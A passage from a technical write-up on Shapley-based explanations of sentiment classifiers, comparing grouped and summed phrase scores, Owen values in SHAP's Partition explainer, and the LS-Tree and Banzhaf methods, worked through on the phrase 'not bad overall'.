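grouped − summed = Σ d(T) × (1/k − t/|T|),

where the sum runs over all combinations with at least one word in P. If T lies entirely inside P, then k = 1 and t = |T|, so the bracket is zero. Only combinations that cross a phrase boundary can make a difference. For "not bad" the calculation is:

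| Combination | d(T) | Part in the summed score | Part in the grouped score |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| bad | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| not, bad | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| not, bad, overall | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Total | | 2.67 | 2.50 |

The whole gap comes from the last combination, the extra emphasis that "overall" adds to "not bad". The phrase "not bad" gets two thirds of that emphasis when it is divided among three words, but only half when it is divided between the phrase and "overall", so the score of "overall" rises from 0.33 to 0.50.

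Some combinations cross a phrase boundary without making the two kinds of score differ. The bracket is also zero when T takes the same number of words from every phrase it touches, so a pair with one word in each of two phrases contributes equally to both. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, derive a similar result for scores that measure how much each group of inputs improves a model's accuracy. They propose using the gap between the grouped and summed scores to measure complex interactions between groups. A large gap is evidence of such interactions, but a small gap doesn't show that the groups interact weakly, because strong interactions between pairs don't affect it and interactions of opposite sign can cancel. Au and colleagues also state that all interactions between just two groups cancel. This is true for pairs of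 single words but not for pairs of phrases, since the running example has only two groups and a gap of 1/6. They partly acknowledge this in a footnote.

Jullum and colleagues give two conditions that together guarantee equal scores: the model's output is a sum of parts that each depend on one group, and the groups are statistically independent. They need independence because their value function estimates the absent inputs from the present ones. Masking requires no such estimate, so the first condition is enough. Sentiment classifiers rarely satisfy it, because one phrase often changes the effect of another.

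Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer summed scores, because they are not proper Shapley values for the groups and take longer to compute. Their argument about time is weaker for a parse tree, because word scores can be calculated once and then added up for any phrase at any level, whereas grouped scores require a new calculation at each level. A phrase's summed score also always equals the total of the summed scores of its parts.

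A less obvious drawback of summing is that longer phrases get larger shares. In "Not at all bad overall", summing would give "not at all bad" four fifths of the value of an interaction among all five words, while grouping would give it half. Word count is a poor reason to give a phrase more credit, and with subword tokens as players, the share would even depend on how the tokenizer splits a word. Grouped scores avoid this, but they depend on the parser's phrase boundaries.

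### When the parser gets the tree wrong

Suppose that the parser joins "bad" to "overall" instead of to "not". The players at level 1 are then "not" and "bad overall", with values of −1 and −3 alone and +3 together. Their grouped scores are

not: [ −1 + (3 − (−3)) ] / 2 = 2.50

bad overall: [ −3 + (3 − (−1)) ] / 2 = 0.50.

The correct tree also gives 2.50 and 0.50, but it assigns the larger score to "not bad" and the smaller to "overall". With the wrong tree, a phrase whose value is −3 on its own gets a mildly positive score. The earlier puzzle of "bad" recurs here at the phrase level because the wrong tree separates "not" from "bad", so the two players split their interaction, 3 − (−1) − (−3) = 7, equally.

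The scores still add up to 3, so checking the total does not reveal that the tree is wrong. The regression's residuals are more useful. With the wrong tree, the fitted model predicts 2.5 for "not" alone (the actual value is −1) and 0.5 for "bad overall" (the actual value is −3). Both predictions are off by 3.5, compared with 0.5 for the correct tree. Reporting the residuals requires no further runs of the classifier. A large residual means that a boundary separates words whose effects the classifier combines. This can also happen with a correct tree, for instance when a negation early in a sentence affects a word near the end, so a large residual is a reason to inspect the phrase rather than proof of a parsing error.

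A misplaced boundary changes the scores only at levels where it separates two players. It doesn't affect the scores of single words, or of complete sentences if the sentence divisions are right. Those divisions come from other software. The *Berkeley Neural Parser* models include neither a tokenizer nor a sentence splitter, and the documentation recommends spaCy for both. If a reviewer leaves out a full stop, two sentences may be parsed as one tree, and the error then affects the top level too.

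Researchers usually measure a parser's accuracy with F1, which combines the share of its constituents that are correct with the share of the correct constituents that it finds. Kitaev and Klein reported an F1 of 95.13 on articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the documentation gives 96.29 for the large English model on a revised version of that test. In *Challenges to Open-Domain Constituency Parsing*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2022) trained the Berkeley parser on news, with BERT as its language model, and found it less accurate on reviews. Its F1 was 95.73 on news, 92.06 on legal texts, and 84.34 on 1,000 sentences from Amazon product reviews.

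The review sentences contain about 12 constituents each, so an F1 of 84 implies nearly two errors per sentence. Some of these errors will be wrong labels on correctly grouped words, which do not affect GrammarSHAP because it uses only the grouping. Yang and colleagues found that parsing accuracy depended more on how far the grammatical patterns differed from those in news than on the number of unfamiliar words. Spelling mistakes can also change the tree and make the classifier's tokenizer split a word into unusual pieces.

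F1 is also less informative about the higher levels, because most constituents are short. In *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers*, Fried, Kitaev and Klein (2019) found that the Berkeley parser with BERT got the whole tree right for 55% of news sentences and 42% of sentences from a web collection that includes reviews. A single error makes a tree incorrect, but many such errors would not affect the phrase that a reader cares about.

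Replacing the parser with a general language model did not help in two studies. In *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers* (2025), every language model tested was less accurate than the Berkeley parser, and all the parsers did much worse outside news. *Contrastive Learning on LLM Back Generation Treebank for Cross-domain Constituency Parsing* (2025) reports poor results for ChatGPT and GPT-4, but better results from using a language model to create training sentences for a specialised parser. The language models tested are several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

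It is safer to check an important phrase's boundaries before reading its score. If the boundaries look doubtful, the next step is to correct the tree by hand and repeat the calculation at that level. Much of the earlier work may be reusable, because a coalition's value depends on which words remain, not on the tree. In the running example, both trees use values from the same table.

### What the published comparison can establish

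Mosca and colleagues tested GrammarSHAP on DistilBERT classifiers for IMDb, a dataset of full film reviews, and SST-2, a two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The classifiers were 93.7% accurate on IMDb and 91.3% accurate on SST-2. The comparison included two existing tools, Kernel SHAP with word scores added up along the parse tree and PartitionSHAP, which works down a binary tree of word groups.

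In a laptop test using ten texts from each dataset, PartitionSHAP took 2 seconds on average, GrammarSHAP took 183, and summed Kernel SHAP took 3,554, or about an hour. These averages combine long reviews with single sentences, so they do not predict the time for either.

GrammarSHAP's speed advantage, three minutes against an hour for summed Kernel SHAP, seems to come from masking words rather than grouping them. GrammarSHAP masked the words it removed, while summed Kernel SHAP replaced them with words from background data. Mosca and colleagues report that switching to masks made their method 60 times faster. The same speedup would cut summed Kernel SHAP's time to about 59 seconds, a third of GrammarSHAP's, so grouping may have slowed GrammarSHAP down. This estimate is rough but plausible, because summed Kernel SHAP runs one regression and GrammarSHAP runs one per level.

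The same problem affects the comparison of quality. Mosca and colleagues showed explanations of reviews with both praise and criticism. Summed Kernel SHAP highlighted only phrases that agreed with the overall label, PartitionSHAP's groups were too coarse to separate details within a sentence, and GrammarSHAP found phrases on both sides. However, an earlier version of GrammarSHAP, which already grouped words but used background data, was also one-sided. It also gave a high score to the separator token, which marks the end of a text in BERT-style models. Replacing a word with this token changed the text's apparent length and shifted the classifier's output. Mosca and colleagues introduced masks to fix both faults.

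| | Background data | Masks |
|---|---|---|
| Summed word scores | One-sided; 3,554 seconds | Not tested |
| Grouped phrase scores | One-sided; separator fault; about 60 times slower than with masks | Both signs; 183 seconds |

The experiment has no result for summed scores with masks, so it cannot separate the effect of grouping from that of masking. The available evidence points to masking, since grouping alone did not produce scores of both signs. Moreover, for a fixed value function, grouped and summed scores can differ only through combinations that take unequal numbers of words from different phrases. These combinations could have strong effects in a real classifier, but the experiment did not measure them.

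Quality was also compared by eye. An explanation that colours the praise green and the criticism red looks right to someone who has read the review, but the classifier may have ignored the praise. The conference poster by Mosca and colleagues lists a quantitative test of faithfulness as future work. Anyone attempting this may have to rebuild the method, because a survey of SHAP methods by Mosca and colleagues from later in 2022 lists no available implementation. The most informative addition would be a test of the untested combination in the table, using the same trees and masks and enough coalitions to keep sampling error small.

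## Dividing a phrase's score among its words with Owen values

In GrammarSHAP, a phrase's score can differ from the sum of its words' scores. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen published in 1977, removes this mismatch. Like the Shapley value, it averages a word's contribution over the orders in which words can arrive, but it uses only orders that keep the words of each phrase together.

"Not bad overall" has six orders. In two of them "overall" arrives between "not" and "bad", and the Owen value leaves these out.

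| Order of arrival | not | bad | overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, overall | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| bad, not, overall | +5 | −3 | +1 |
| overall, not, bad | −1 | +4 | 0 |
| overall, bad, not | +6 | −3 | 0 |
| Average (Owen value) | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The scores of "not" and "bad" now sum to 2.5, the grouped Shapley value of "not bad". "Bad" is still slightly positive because the two words split their interaction of 6 equally.

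### The formula and why the sums agree

Sussek and Heindorf (2026), in *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values*, use Owen values to explain predictions about networks that change over time. Their groups are events and the members of a group are the event's features, but the formula is the same for phrases and words. If word i belongs to phrase P and the text has k phrases, then

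Ω(i) = Σ Σ w(H) × w(S) × [ v(H ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(H ∪ S) ].

The outer sum runs over every set H of other phrases, each kept whole. The inner sum runs over every set S of other words from P. The weights are

w(H) = |H|! (k − |H| − 1)! / k!

w(S) = |S|! (|P| − |S| − 1)! / |P|!

where |H| counts phrases and |S| and |P| count words. These are the usual Shapley weights, applied once to the order of the phrases and once to the order of the words within P.

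The Owen values of the words in P always sum to P's grouped Shapley value. For a fixed H, the inner sum is an ordinary Shapley value for word i in a game where only the words of P are players and the phrases in H are already present. By efficiency, these values add up to v(H ∪ P) − v(H), the change in v from adding P to H. Averaging this change over H with the weights w(H) gives the grouped Shapley value of P. In the example, "not" and "bad" have values that sum to 2 when "overall" is absent and 3 when it is present, which averages to 2.5.

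The same scores come from a calculation in two steps. The first step finds the grouped score that "not bad" would have if only some of its words existed. This is −1 with "not" alone, −3 with "bad" alone and 2.5 with both. The second step treats these three numbers as coalition values and computes Shapley values from them:

not: [ −1 + (2.5 − (−3)) ] / 2 = 2.25

bad: [ −3 + (2.5 − (−1)) ] / 2 = 0.25.

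Sussek and Heindorf use the two steps to save computation. They sample combinations of the other groups and subsets of the group they are explaining, then run the model on every pairing. With 100 combinations and 50 subsets, this takes about 5,000 runs, however many groups there are.

### Phrases inside phrases

A parse tree has many layers, so the calculation has to repeat at every node. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, a method for explaining image classifiers, write this as a recursion. Let Q be the text that is already present, T a node with m children, and T′ the child that contains word i. Then

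Ω(i; Q, T) = Σ Ω(i; Q ∪ U, T′) / [ m × C(m − 1, |U|) ],

where U runs over all sets of the other children, and C(m − 1, |U|) is the number of such sets that have the same size as U. The recursion ends at the word itself, where the value is v(Q ∪ {i}) − v(Q). It starts with Q empty and T the whole text. With two children, T′ and its sibling T″, the formula becomes

Ω(i; Q, T) = ½ Ω(i; Q, T′) + ½ Ω(i; Q ∪ T″, T′).

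For "not", this gives a quarter of each of the four changes in the table, −1, +5, −1 and +6, and so 2.25 again.

Rashid and colleagues knew of no earlier publication of the two-child formula, although *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) had described a general scheme for nested groups. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, print a formula for several layers that multiplies by the binomial coefficients instead of dividing by them. Its weights don't sum to 1, so the recursion above is safer to program.

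The recursion gives each word one score, and a phrase's score at any level is the sum of its words' scores. These sums match GrammarSHAP's scores at the first division of the text, which in the running example is into "not bad" and "overall". Below that, the two methods give different word scores because GrammarSHAP lets its players arrive in any order, while the recursion keeps the larger phrases together. Using the phrases of a lower level as the groups in the one-layer formula matches GrammarSHAP at that level, but the sums may then differ from its scores for larger phrases.

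### What the word scores lose

The Owen value keeps efficiency, dummy and additivity but gives up part of symmetry. Symmetry still holds between words of the same phrase and between whole phrases, but a comparison of words from different phrases partly reflects the tree. Suppose a classifier adds 1 to its output only when all three words of "not bad overall" are present. The words behave identically, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Their Owen values are 1/4 for "not", 1/4 for "bad" and 1/2 for "overall", because "not" and "bad" share a phrase and "overall" forms one by itself.

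Zhou and colleagues consider the change an improvement for images, where neighbouring pixels work together. They also replace the dummy axiom with a group version, in which every member of a group scores zero if the group never changes the output. The Owen value does not satisfy this. If one word of a phrase adds 1 to the output and another subtracts 1, the phrase has no effect, but the words have Owen values of +1 and −1. These scores are more useful than two zeros, since a reader would want to see that the two effects cancel.

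At each node, the recursion divides an interaction's dividend equally among the children that contain its words. The dividend of a two-word interaction stays undivided until the tree separates the words, and then each word gets half. This is true for every tree, so the tree can affect only how interactions among three or more words are divided. If a classifier has no such interactions, its Owen values equal its Shapley values. The SHAP documentation notes this equality for linear models, which have no interactions, but it also holds when words interact only in pairs.

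Owen values lose some of the symmetry of Shapley values, but calculating them uses fewer fragments of text. Rashid and colleagues give an example with six players in groups of two, three and one. The Owen value of a player in the pair is a weighted average of eight changes in the output, whereas its Shapley value is a weighted average of 32. In the Owen calculation, the player's own group can be incomplete, but every other group is either whole or absent. For text, this avoids many scrambled inputs.

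### How SHAP's Partition explainer works

PartitionSHAP, the fastest of the tools that Mosca and colleagues compared, implements this recursion. The SHAP library calls it the Partition explainer and uses it by default for text classifiers. It needs a binary tree, in which every node above the tokens has exactly two children. By default, it builds this tree without a parser, using a scoring rule to repeatedly join neighbouring groups of tokens.

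A developer's walkthrough in Chinese, *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, traces the calculation for "What a great movie! if you have no taste." The rule joins "have" to "no" and only then adds "taste", although grammar would first join "no taste". The main division is sensible, with the praise on one side and the condition on the other. The classifier, a DistilBERT model, gives these log-odds of "positive":

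| Text that stays | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| (none) | −0.69 |
| What a great movie! | 8.45 |
| if you have no taste. | −3.03 |
| Both | 8.78 |

The condition lowers the log-odds by 2.34 when it is added first and raises them by 0.33 when it is added after the praise. Its score is the average, −1.00, and the praise scores 10.47. The classifier misses the sarcasm, since adding the condition to the praise makes the prediction slightly more positive. This can't be seen from the condition's score, which is negative only because of the condition's effect without the praise.

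The explainer then divides each half in the same way. Every split requires two runs of the classifier, one for each child without its sibling. Each child then returns to the queue twice, once with its sibling absent and once with it present, and with half the previous weight. The number of cases per node therefore doubles at every step down the tree. In a balanced tree the number of nodes also doubles, so each layer costs four times as much as the one above it. For n tokens the total is ⅔(n² − 1) runs, or 170 for 16 tokens, compared with 65,536 coalitions for exact Shapley values. (The closed form in *ShapBPT* has an exponent that is too small by one, and gives zero runs for a tree with a single split.)

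How many runs the grouping saves depends on the tree's shape. If every split separates a single token from the rest, a full calculation for 16 tokens takes 65,534 runs, almost as many as without the grouping. English parse trees often resemble this shape because clauses tend to nest towards the end of a sentence. A grammatical tree can therefore require many more runs than SHAP's default tree.

The explainer limits the number of times it runs the model, by default to 500 in an older version of SHAP's *_partition.py*. The sarcastic sentence has 11 tokens plus start and end markers, and needs 494 runs by a count of the nodes in its tree. The version in the walkthrough allowed only about half as many. It never split "if you have no taste.", so it divided the clause's score of −1.00 equally among six tokens, including the full stop. The −0.17 for "taste" is therefore one sixth of the clause's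 score and doesn't measure the effect of "taste" itself.

Longer reviews far exceed the budget. A balanced tree with 100 tokens would need about 6,700 runs. SHAP's example *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, which uses film reviews cut to 500 characters, therefore shows many scores for chunks of text. One chunk, "hardly profound", is a reasonable unit and has a log-odds score of −1.057. But the chunks "fights with the great Van" and "Damme kick style," split the name of the actor Van Damme. The chunks also depend on the scale, since "hardly" and "profound" have separate scores when the same example explains probabilities.

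The code next splits the part of the text with the largest weighted change in the output. This is efficient when one passage dominates the review. It works badly for a clause in which praise and criticism cancel, because the whole clause hardly changes the output and the budget may run out before the explainer splits it. This may be partly why Mosca and colleagues found PartitionSHAP too coarse to separate details within a sentence. Another example from the SHAP library, *Partition explainer*, notes that with unlimited runs the method gives the same answer as SHAP's exact explainer. For an important text, it is worth raising the budget until the scores stop changing.

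Another setting, `fixed_context`, needs only two runs per split because it considers each phrase only with its sibling absent, or only with it present. If the sibling is absent, the code stores the interaction between the two children at the node where they join. For "Not bad overall", the stored values are the dividends calculated earlier, and the 6 at "not bad" shows the reversal. However, the code then divides the interactions among the tokens in proportion to phrase length, so the final word scores are not Owen values. The stored values are therefore a better place to look for reversals.

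### Supplying a parse tree

SHAP accepts a tree as a matrix in the format of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. Each row joins two existing nodes and creates a new one. With the two markers, "Not bad overall" has five tokens, numbered 0 to 4, and needs four rows:

| Nodes joined | New node | Tokens in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (not) and 2 (bad) | 5 | 2 |
| 5 (not bad) and 3 (overall) | 6 | 3 |
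| 0 (start marker) and 6 (the review) | 7 | 4 |
| 7 and 4 (end marker) | 8 | 5 |

Each row contains the numbers of the two joined nodes, a distance and the token count. The recursion uses only the sign of the distance, and it does not split a node whose distance is negative. This is a convenient way to keep together the subword tokens of a rare word or the pieces of "don't". The code still divides the node's score equally among its tokens, so the word's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

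SHAP's documentation describes a `partition_tree` argument that is missing from the constructor's signature. The older source code reads the tree from the `clustering` attribute of the masker, the object that removes words. Since every review has its own parse tree, this attribute should be a function that takes the text and returns its matrix. The markers add two splits at the top, which waste work because SHAP never masks the markers. In the walkthrough, the classifier ran four times on each distinct input. Caching the outputs would avoid this repetition.

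*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines constituency parsing with Owen values from the SHAP package to divide the reward for a generated text among its parts during language model training.

### Making the tree binary

Parsers often produce nodes with three or more children, for instance for a list of adjectives. The Partition explainer can't use such a node directly, so someone has to insert extra nodes that grammar does not provide. Suppose that a parser had placed "not", "bad" and "overall" side by side under a single node. Joining either pair of neighbours first makes the tree binary, but the scores differ:

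| Tree | not | bad | overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three children | 2.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| ((not bad) overall) | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| (not (bad overall)) | 2.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The differences come entirely from the interaction of 1 among all three words. The word outside the pair gets half of it, and the two words in the pair get a quarter each. This difference can change the sign of a word's score. If a word's other effects summed to −0.3, it would score +0.2 outside the pair and −0.05 inside it.

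Long lists can produce larger distortions. Suppose a node has five adjectives as children, and a program makes it binary by separating the first adjective, then the second, and so on. The first adjective gets 1/2 of any interaction among all five, the second gets 1/4, the third 1/8, and the last two 1/16 each. With the original node, each would get 1/5. Starting from the other end reverses the shares. Joining the adjectives into a more balanced tree makes the shares more equal and reduces the number of runs, but it still adds groupings that the grammar lacks.

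With three children, averaging the scores over all three possible pairings restores the original values exactly, but takes about three times as much computation. SHAP's Coalition explainer also avoids the problem, because it accepts nodes with any number of children. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* tests it on a model that predicts house prices from eight features. It reproduced the exact Shapley values when all eight features were under one node, and the Partition explainer's scores when the tree was binary. The computation at a node with K children grows as 2^K, which is practical for most phrases but not for very long lists. If only the Partition explainer is available, computing the scores with two different binary trees shows whether the choice of tree matters for that review.

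### Do better trees give better scores?

The best recent evidence comes from images, where Rashid and colleagues applied the same recursion to two kinds of tree. One repeatedly cuts the image in half, as SHAP does. The other merges neighbouring areas of similar colour, so its regions tend to follow the outlines of objects. Across seven experiments with different models and datasets, the colour-based tree generally gave scores that matched the objects better and tracked the model's output more closely. In a test on 100 images, leaving colour out of the merging rule reduced the best overlap with the object by 24%. When 20 people ranked explanations from four methods, the colour-based tree came first in 51% of the rankings and the halving tree in 6%, though this measures how helpful people find the explanations, not how faithful they are.

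One of the seven experiments helps to explain the advantage. It used an artificial model that outputs the share of the object's pixels that remain visible. This model is linear, so its exact Owen values are the same for every tree. The tree based on colour still did better, which can only be because it reached the relevant details within a limited number of runs. A good tree therefore helps partly by improving the approximation. This benefit disappears for a short sentence that SHAP can calculate in full, leaving only the tree's effect on interactions among three or more units.

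Zhou and colleagues make the stronger claim that Owen values can be unstable or misleading if the groups are badly chosen. They require coarse and fine segments to be consistent, and report better results than seven variants of SHAP on five image datasets and one tabular dataset. Neither study tested text. In a parse tree, small phrases always nest inside larger ones, but a classifier may combine words across those boundaries, so some methods derive the tree from the classifier itself. Testing whether grammar helps would require running the Partition explainer on the same reviews with its default tree and with parse trees, using the same masks and budget.

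## Fitting word scores to the nodes of a parse tree

SHAP's Partition explainer runs the classifier on many combinations of phrases. LS-Tree, the method of Chen and Jordan, runs it once for each node of the parse tree, keeping that node's words and removing everything else. It then looks for word scores that add up, as nearly as possible, to the value of every node. The scores ψ(i) minimise

Σ [ v(S) − Σ ψ(i) ]²

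where the outer sum runs over the nodes S and the inner one over the words i in S. Unlike Kernel SHAP, LS-Tree uses only the nodes, weights them equally and leaves the total free.

At the minimum, the errors of all nodes that contain a given word sum to zero. For "Not bad overall", this gives scores of 1.375 for "not", −0.625 for "bad" and 1.125 for "overall".

| Node | v | Sum of word scores | Error |
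|---|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | 1.375 | −2.375 |
| bad | −3 | −0.625 | −2.375 |
| overall | 0 | 1.125 | −1.125 |
| not bad | +2 | 0.750 | +1.250 |
| not bad overall | +3 | 1.875 | +1.125 |

The scores sum to 1.875 instead of 3, because the whole sentence is only one of five equally weighted values. "Bad" now has a negative score, which looks more sensible than its Shapley value of +0.33. But "overall" scores almost as much as "not", although it is neutral alone and adds only 1 to "not bad". The fit predicts 0.75 for "not bad" instead of 2, which also lowers its prediction for the whole sentence, and it raises "overall" to partly compensate. Even if "overall" never changed the output, it would score 0.75, so LS-Tree breaks the dummy axiom. Forcing the scores to add up to 3 inflates "overall" further. The best fit then gives 1.6 to "not", −0.4 to "bad" and 1.8 to "overall", which becomes the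 highest-scoring word.

### The Banzhaf value and the theorem behind LS-Tree

Chen and Jordan justify their scores with the Banzhaf value, which averages a word's effect over all the coalitions it can join and weights each coalition equally:

B(i) = (1 / 2^(n−1)) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over the coalitions without word i. "Not" changes the value by −1, +5, −1 and +6 when it joins the empty text, "bad", "overall" and "bad overall", so its Banzhaf value is 2.25. "Bad" and "overall" each get 0.25.

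These values sum to 2.75. The missing 0.25 comes from the interaction among all three words. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) gives a formula in which each member of a group of t words receives the group's dividend divided by 2^(t−1). Together, two words therefore receive all of their dividend, three words receive three quarters of theirs, and four words receive half.

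The Banzhaf value satisfies 2-efficiency instead of efficiency. This means that if two players merge, the new player's value is the sum of their old values. Merging "not" and "bad" gives a phrase with a value of 2.5, which equals 2.25 + 0.25. The Banzhaf value therefore removes the mismatch between grouped and summed scores for two-word phrases, but not in general for longer ones, because a merger can change the values of the other players. For example, merging "not" and "bad" raises the value of "overall" from 0.25 to 0.50.

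The LS-Tree theorem states that LS-Tree is the only scoring rule with two properties. First, when the value of every coalition is known, the rule gives the Banzhaf values. Second, when some coalitions are missing, adding one of them with a value equal to the sum of its words' scores leaves all the scores unchanged. The proof fills in the missing coalitions one by one until none are missing.

The second property, which Chen and Jordan call consistency, is a strong assumption about the classifier. In the running example, it implies a value of 1.375 + 1.125 = 2.5 for "not overall" and −0.625 + 1.125 = 0.5 for "bad overall". The actual values are −1 and −3, so both estimates have the wrong sign. Chen and Jordan argue that people are unlikely to accept arbitrary combinations of words as interpretable, so it is reasonable to measure the grammatical units and extrapolate to the rest. That is a good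 reason not to show "bad overall" to a reader, but a weaker reason to estimate its value, since running the classifier once more would give the actual one.

The first property has a mathematical problem. The proof cites a 1992 result by Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman that Banzhaf values are the coefficients of the best additive fit to all coalitions. As Marichal and Mathonet restate it, that fit includes a constant term, and the LS-Tree objective has none. Without the constant, fitting all eight coalitions of the running example gives 1.375, −0.625 and −0.625, whereas the Banzhaf values are 2.25, 0.25 and 0.25. Each score is too low by 0.875. Solving both problems for a text with n words shows that the gap is always the same for every word:

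B(i) − ψ(i) = Σ ψ(j) − (1 / 2^(n−1)) × Σ v(S),

where the sums run over all words j and all coalitions S, so nothing on the right depends on i.

The theorem therefore holds only up to an equal shift in every word's score. The shift preserves the ranking of the words and the differences between their scores, but it can change their signs. Filling in the two missing coalitions as consistency requires gives Banzhaf values of 2.25, 0.25 and 2.00, and LS-Tree's scores are each 0.875 lower. The negative score for "bad" thus comes from the missing constant and is not evidence that LS-Tree has accounted for the negation.

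In *Kernel Banzhaf*, Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) estimate Banzhaf values directly by regression. They code a present player as +½ and an absent one as −½, and prove that ordinary least squares with no constant term, fitted over all coalitions, gives the exact values. For larger problems they sample coalitions in pairs, each with its complement. They tested the method on eight datasets, none of them text. On a credit dataset with 20 features, using 400 runs of the model, the median squared error was 0.09% of the squared size of the true values, against 1.58% for plain random sampling.

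The two methods also give the classifier very different inputs. For a 20-word sentence, 98% of the comparisons used to compute a word's Banzhaf value add that word to a set of 5 to 14 others. LS-Tree runs the classifier on 39 nodes if the tree is binary, and 20 of those are single words.

### Interaction scores for nodes

LS-Tree also gives each phrase an interaction score, which measures how much the fitted word scores change when the phrase's node is added to the fit. The idea comes from Cook's distance, which measures how strongly one data point influences a regression. The calculation leaves out the node's ancestors, all the larger phrases that contain it, because they contain the same words and would already have changed the scores.

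For "not bad", the steps are:

1. Leave out the whole sentence and "not bad". Only the single words remain, so their scores equal their values: −1, −3 and 0.
2. Add "not bad", whose value is 2. The sum of its word scores is −4, so the fit has to absorb a difference of 6. It raises "not" and "bad" by 2 each, giving 1, −1 and 0.
3. Add up the changes: 2 + 2 = +4.

If the whole sentence had stayed in the fit, adding "not bad" would have changed the total by only 0.625.

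Adding the whole sentence changes the scores to 1.375, −0.625 and 1.125, so the sentence's interaction score is 0.375 + 0.375 + 1.125 = +1.875. Besides this signed score, Chen and Jordan use an absolute version, the straight-line distance between the scores before and after, which is 2.83 for "not bad" and 1.24 for the sentence. A single word's interaction score is its value when run alone.

If a classifier only adds up word weights, every phrase scores zero. But a phrase can also have a nonzero score when its parts don't interact. If "overall" never changed the output, the whole sentence would still score 1.25, because the fit does not fully account for the interaction between "not" and "bad" one level down. The plain surplus, a node's value minus the values of its children, avoids this spillover and needs the same classifier runs. The surplus is 6 for "not bad" and 1 for the sentence, and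 the sentence's surplus would be 0 if "overall" had no effect. The surplus therefore seems the better number to print on the tree for locating a reversal.

LS-Tree takes little compute. A 20-word sentence with a binary tree takes 40 runs of the classifier, including one for the empty text, whatever the tree's shape. For 16 tokens, LS-Tree takes 32 runs, while the Partition explainer needs 170 even with a balanced tree. The arithmetic grows with the cube of the number of words, because the algorithm works down from the root and updates the previous fit instead of solving each fit from scratch. Even for a review of 326 words, the IMDb average, this is tens of millions of simple operations, which should take far less time than running a large network about 650 times.

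### Experiments on four kinds of classifier

Chen and Jordan's paper, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in April 2020, compares four classifiers that were common then: a bag-of-words model, a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and BERT. The bag-of-words model adds up a fixed weight for each word and ignores word order. The CNN detects patterns in short runs of adjacent words. The LSTM processes the text in order and stores information about what came earlier. Chen and Jordan trained each classifier on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), IMDb film reviews and Yelp business reviews.

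The researchers measured how far each network departed from simple addition by correlating its LS-Tree word scores with the bag-of-words weights in each text and averaging the correlations.

| | Bag-of-words | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, accuracy | 82% | 85% | 85% | 93% |
| SST, correlation | 1.000 | 0.591 | 0.580 | 0.465 |
| IMDb, accuracy | 94% | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| IMDb, correlation | 1.000 | 0.442 | 0.552 | 0.321 |
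| Yelp, accuracy | 94% | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| Yelp, correlation | 1.000 | 0.683 | 0.684 | 0.476 |

BERT had the lowest correlation on every dataset, and Chen and Jordan conclude that it is the most nonlinear of the four models. The missing constant doesn't affect this comparison, since shifting all the scores equally leaves a correlation unchanged. But a network that only added up word weights would also have a low correlation if its weights differed from those of the bag-of-words model. A high correlation can also be misleading. For "Funny but perilously slight", BERT's correlation was 0.938, yet its strongest interaction was at the node that joins "funny" to "but perilously slight". The researchers therefore also recorded how high in the tree the strongest interactions were, and BERT's were the highest on average.

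The scores explain the log probability of one class, which levels off near certainty as the probability does, so even a purely additive classifier can appear to have interactions. The bag-of-words model's scores at the phrase nodes were exactly zero, which suggests that the linear score was used for this model instead of the log probability. This difference in scale may account for some of the networks' apparent nonlinearity.

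Their most informative experiment concerns words that signal negation or contrast. For each such word, they compared the average interaction score of the word alone, and of the node directly above it, with the average for all nodes. A value of 2 in the table means twice the average for all nodes.

| Dataset and classifier | "not" alone | Node above "not" | "but" alone | Node above "but" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
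| SST, bag-of-words | 6.32 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| SST, CNN | 4.59 | 1.67 | 1.44 | 1.69 |
| SST, LSTM | 2.58 | 1.75 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| SST, BERT | 4.38 | 1.71 | 1.76 | 2.15 |
| IMDb, bag-of-words | 2.68 | 0 | 0.26 | 0 |
| IMDb, CNN | 0.82 | 1.05 | 0.02 | 3.44 |
| IMDb, LSTM | 3.09 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 2.22 |
| IMDb, BERT | 2.06 | 1.62 | 1.80 | 3.39 |
| Yelp, bag-of-words | 8.49 | 0 | 1.02 | 0 |
| Yelp, CNN | 3.47 | 2.29 | 0.93 | 2.45 |
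| Yelp, LSTM | 5.95 | 2.17 | 1.68 | 1.71 |
| Yelp, BERT | 2.11 | 1.38 | 0.66 | 2.45 |

In all three networks on all three datasets, "but" has a higher score at the node above it than alone, so its effect comes mainly from combining with other words. "Not" has a higher score alone in eight of the nine cases. The networks respond strongly to "not" by itself, probably because, as Chen and Jordan suggest, it is more common in one class of reviews than in the other. On SST, BERT's scores for "though", "although" and "despite" follow the same pattern as for "not", at about 3 alone and between 1.2 and 1.7 at the node above.

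The comparison somewhat overstates how much the phrases stand out. The average for all nodes must include single words, since it is 0.153 for the bag-of-words model on SST even though that model's phrases all score zero. Many single words are neutral, so a phrase can easily exceed the average. A comparison with other phrases would be stricter. The ratios also hide differences between the classifiers. Chen and Jordan say that the CNN and the LSTM catch up with BERT on Yelp, but BERT's average interaction there is several times larger. Multiplying each ratio by its model's average gives 1.03 for the node above "not" in BERT, 0.49 in the LSTM and 0.37 in the CNN.

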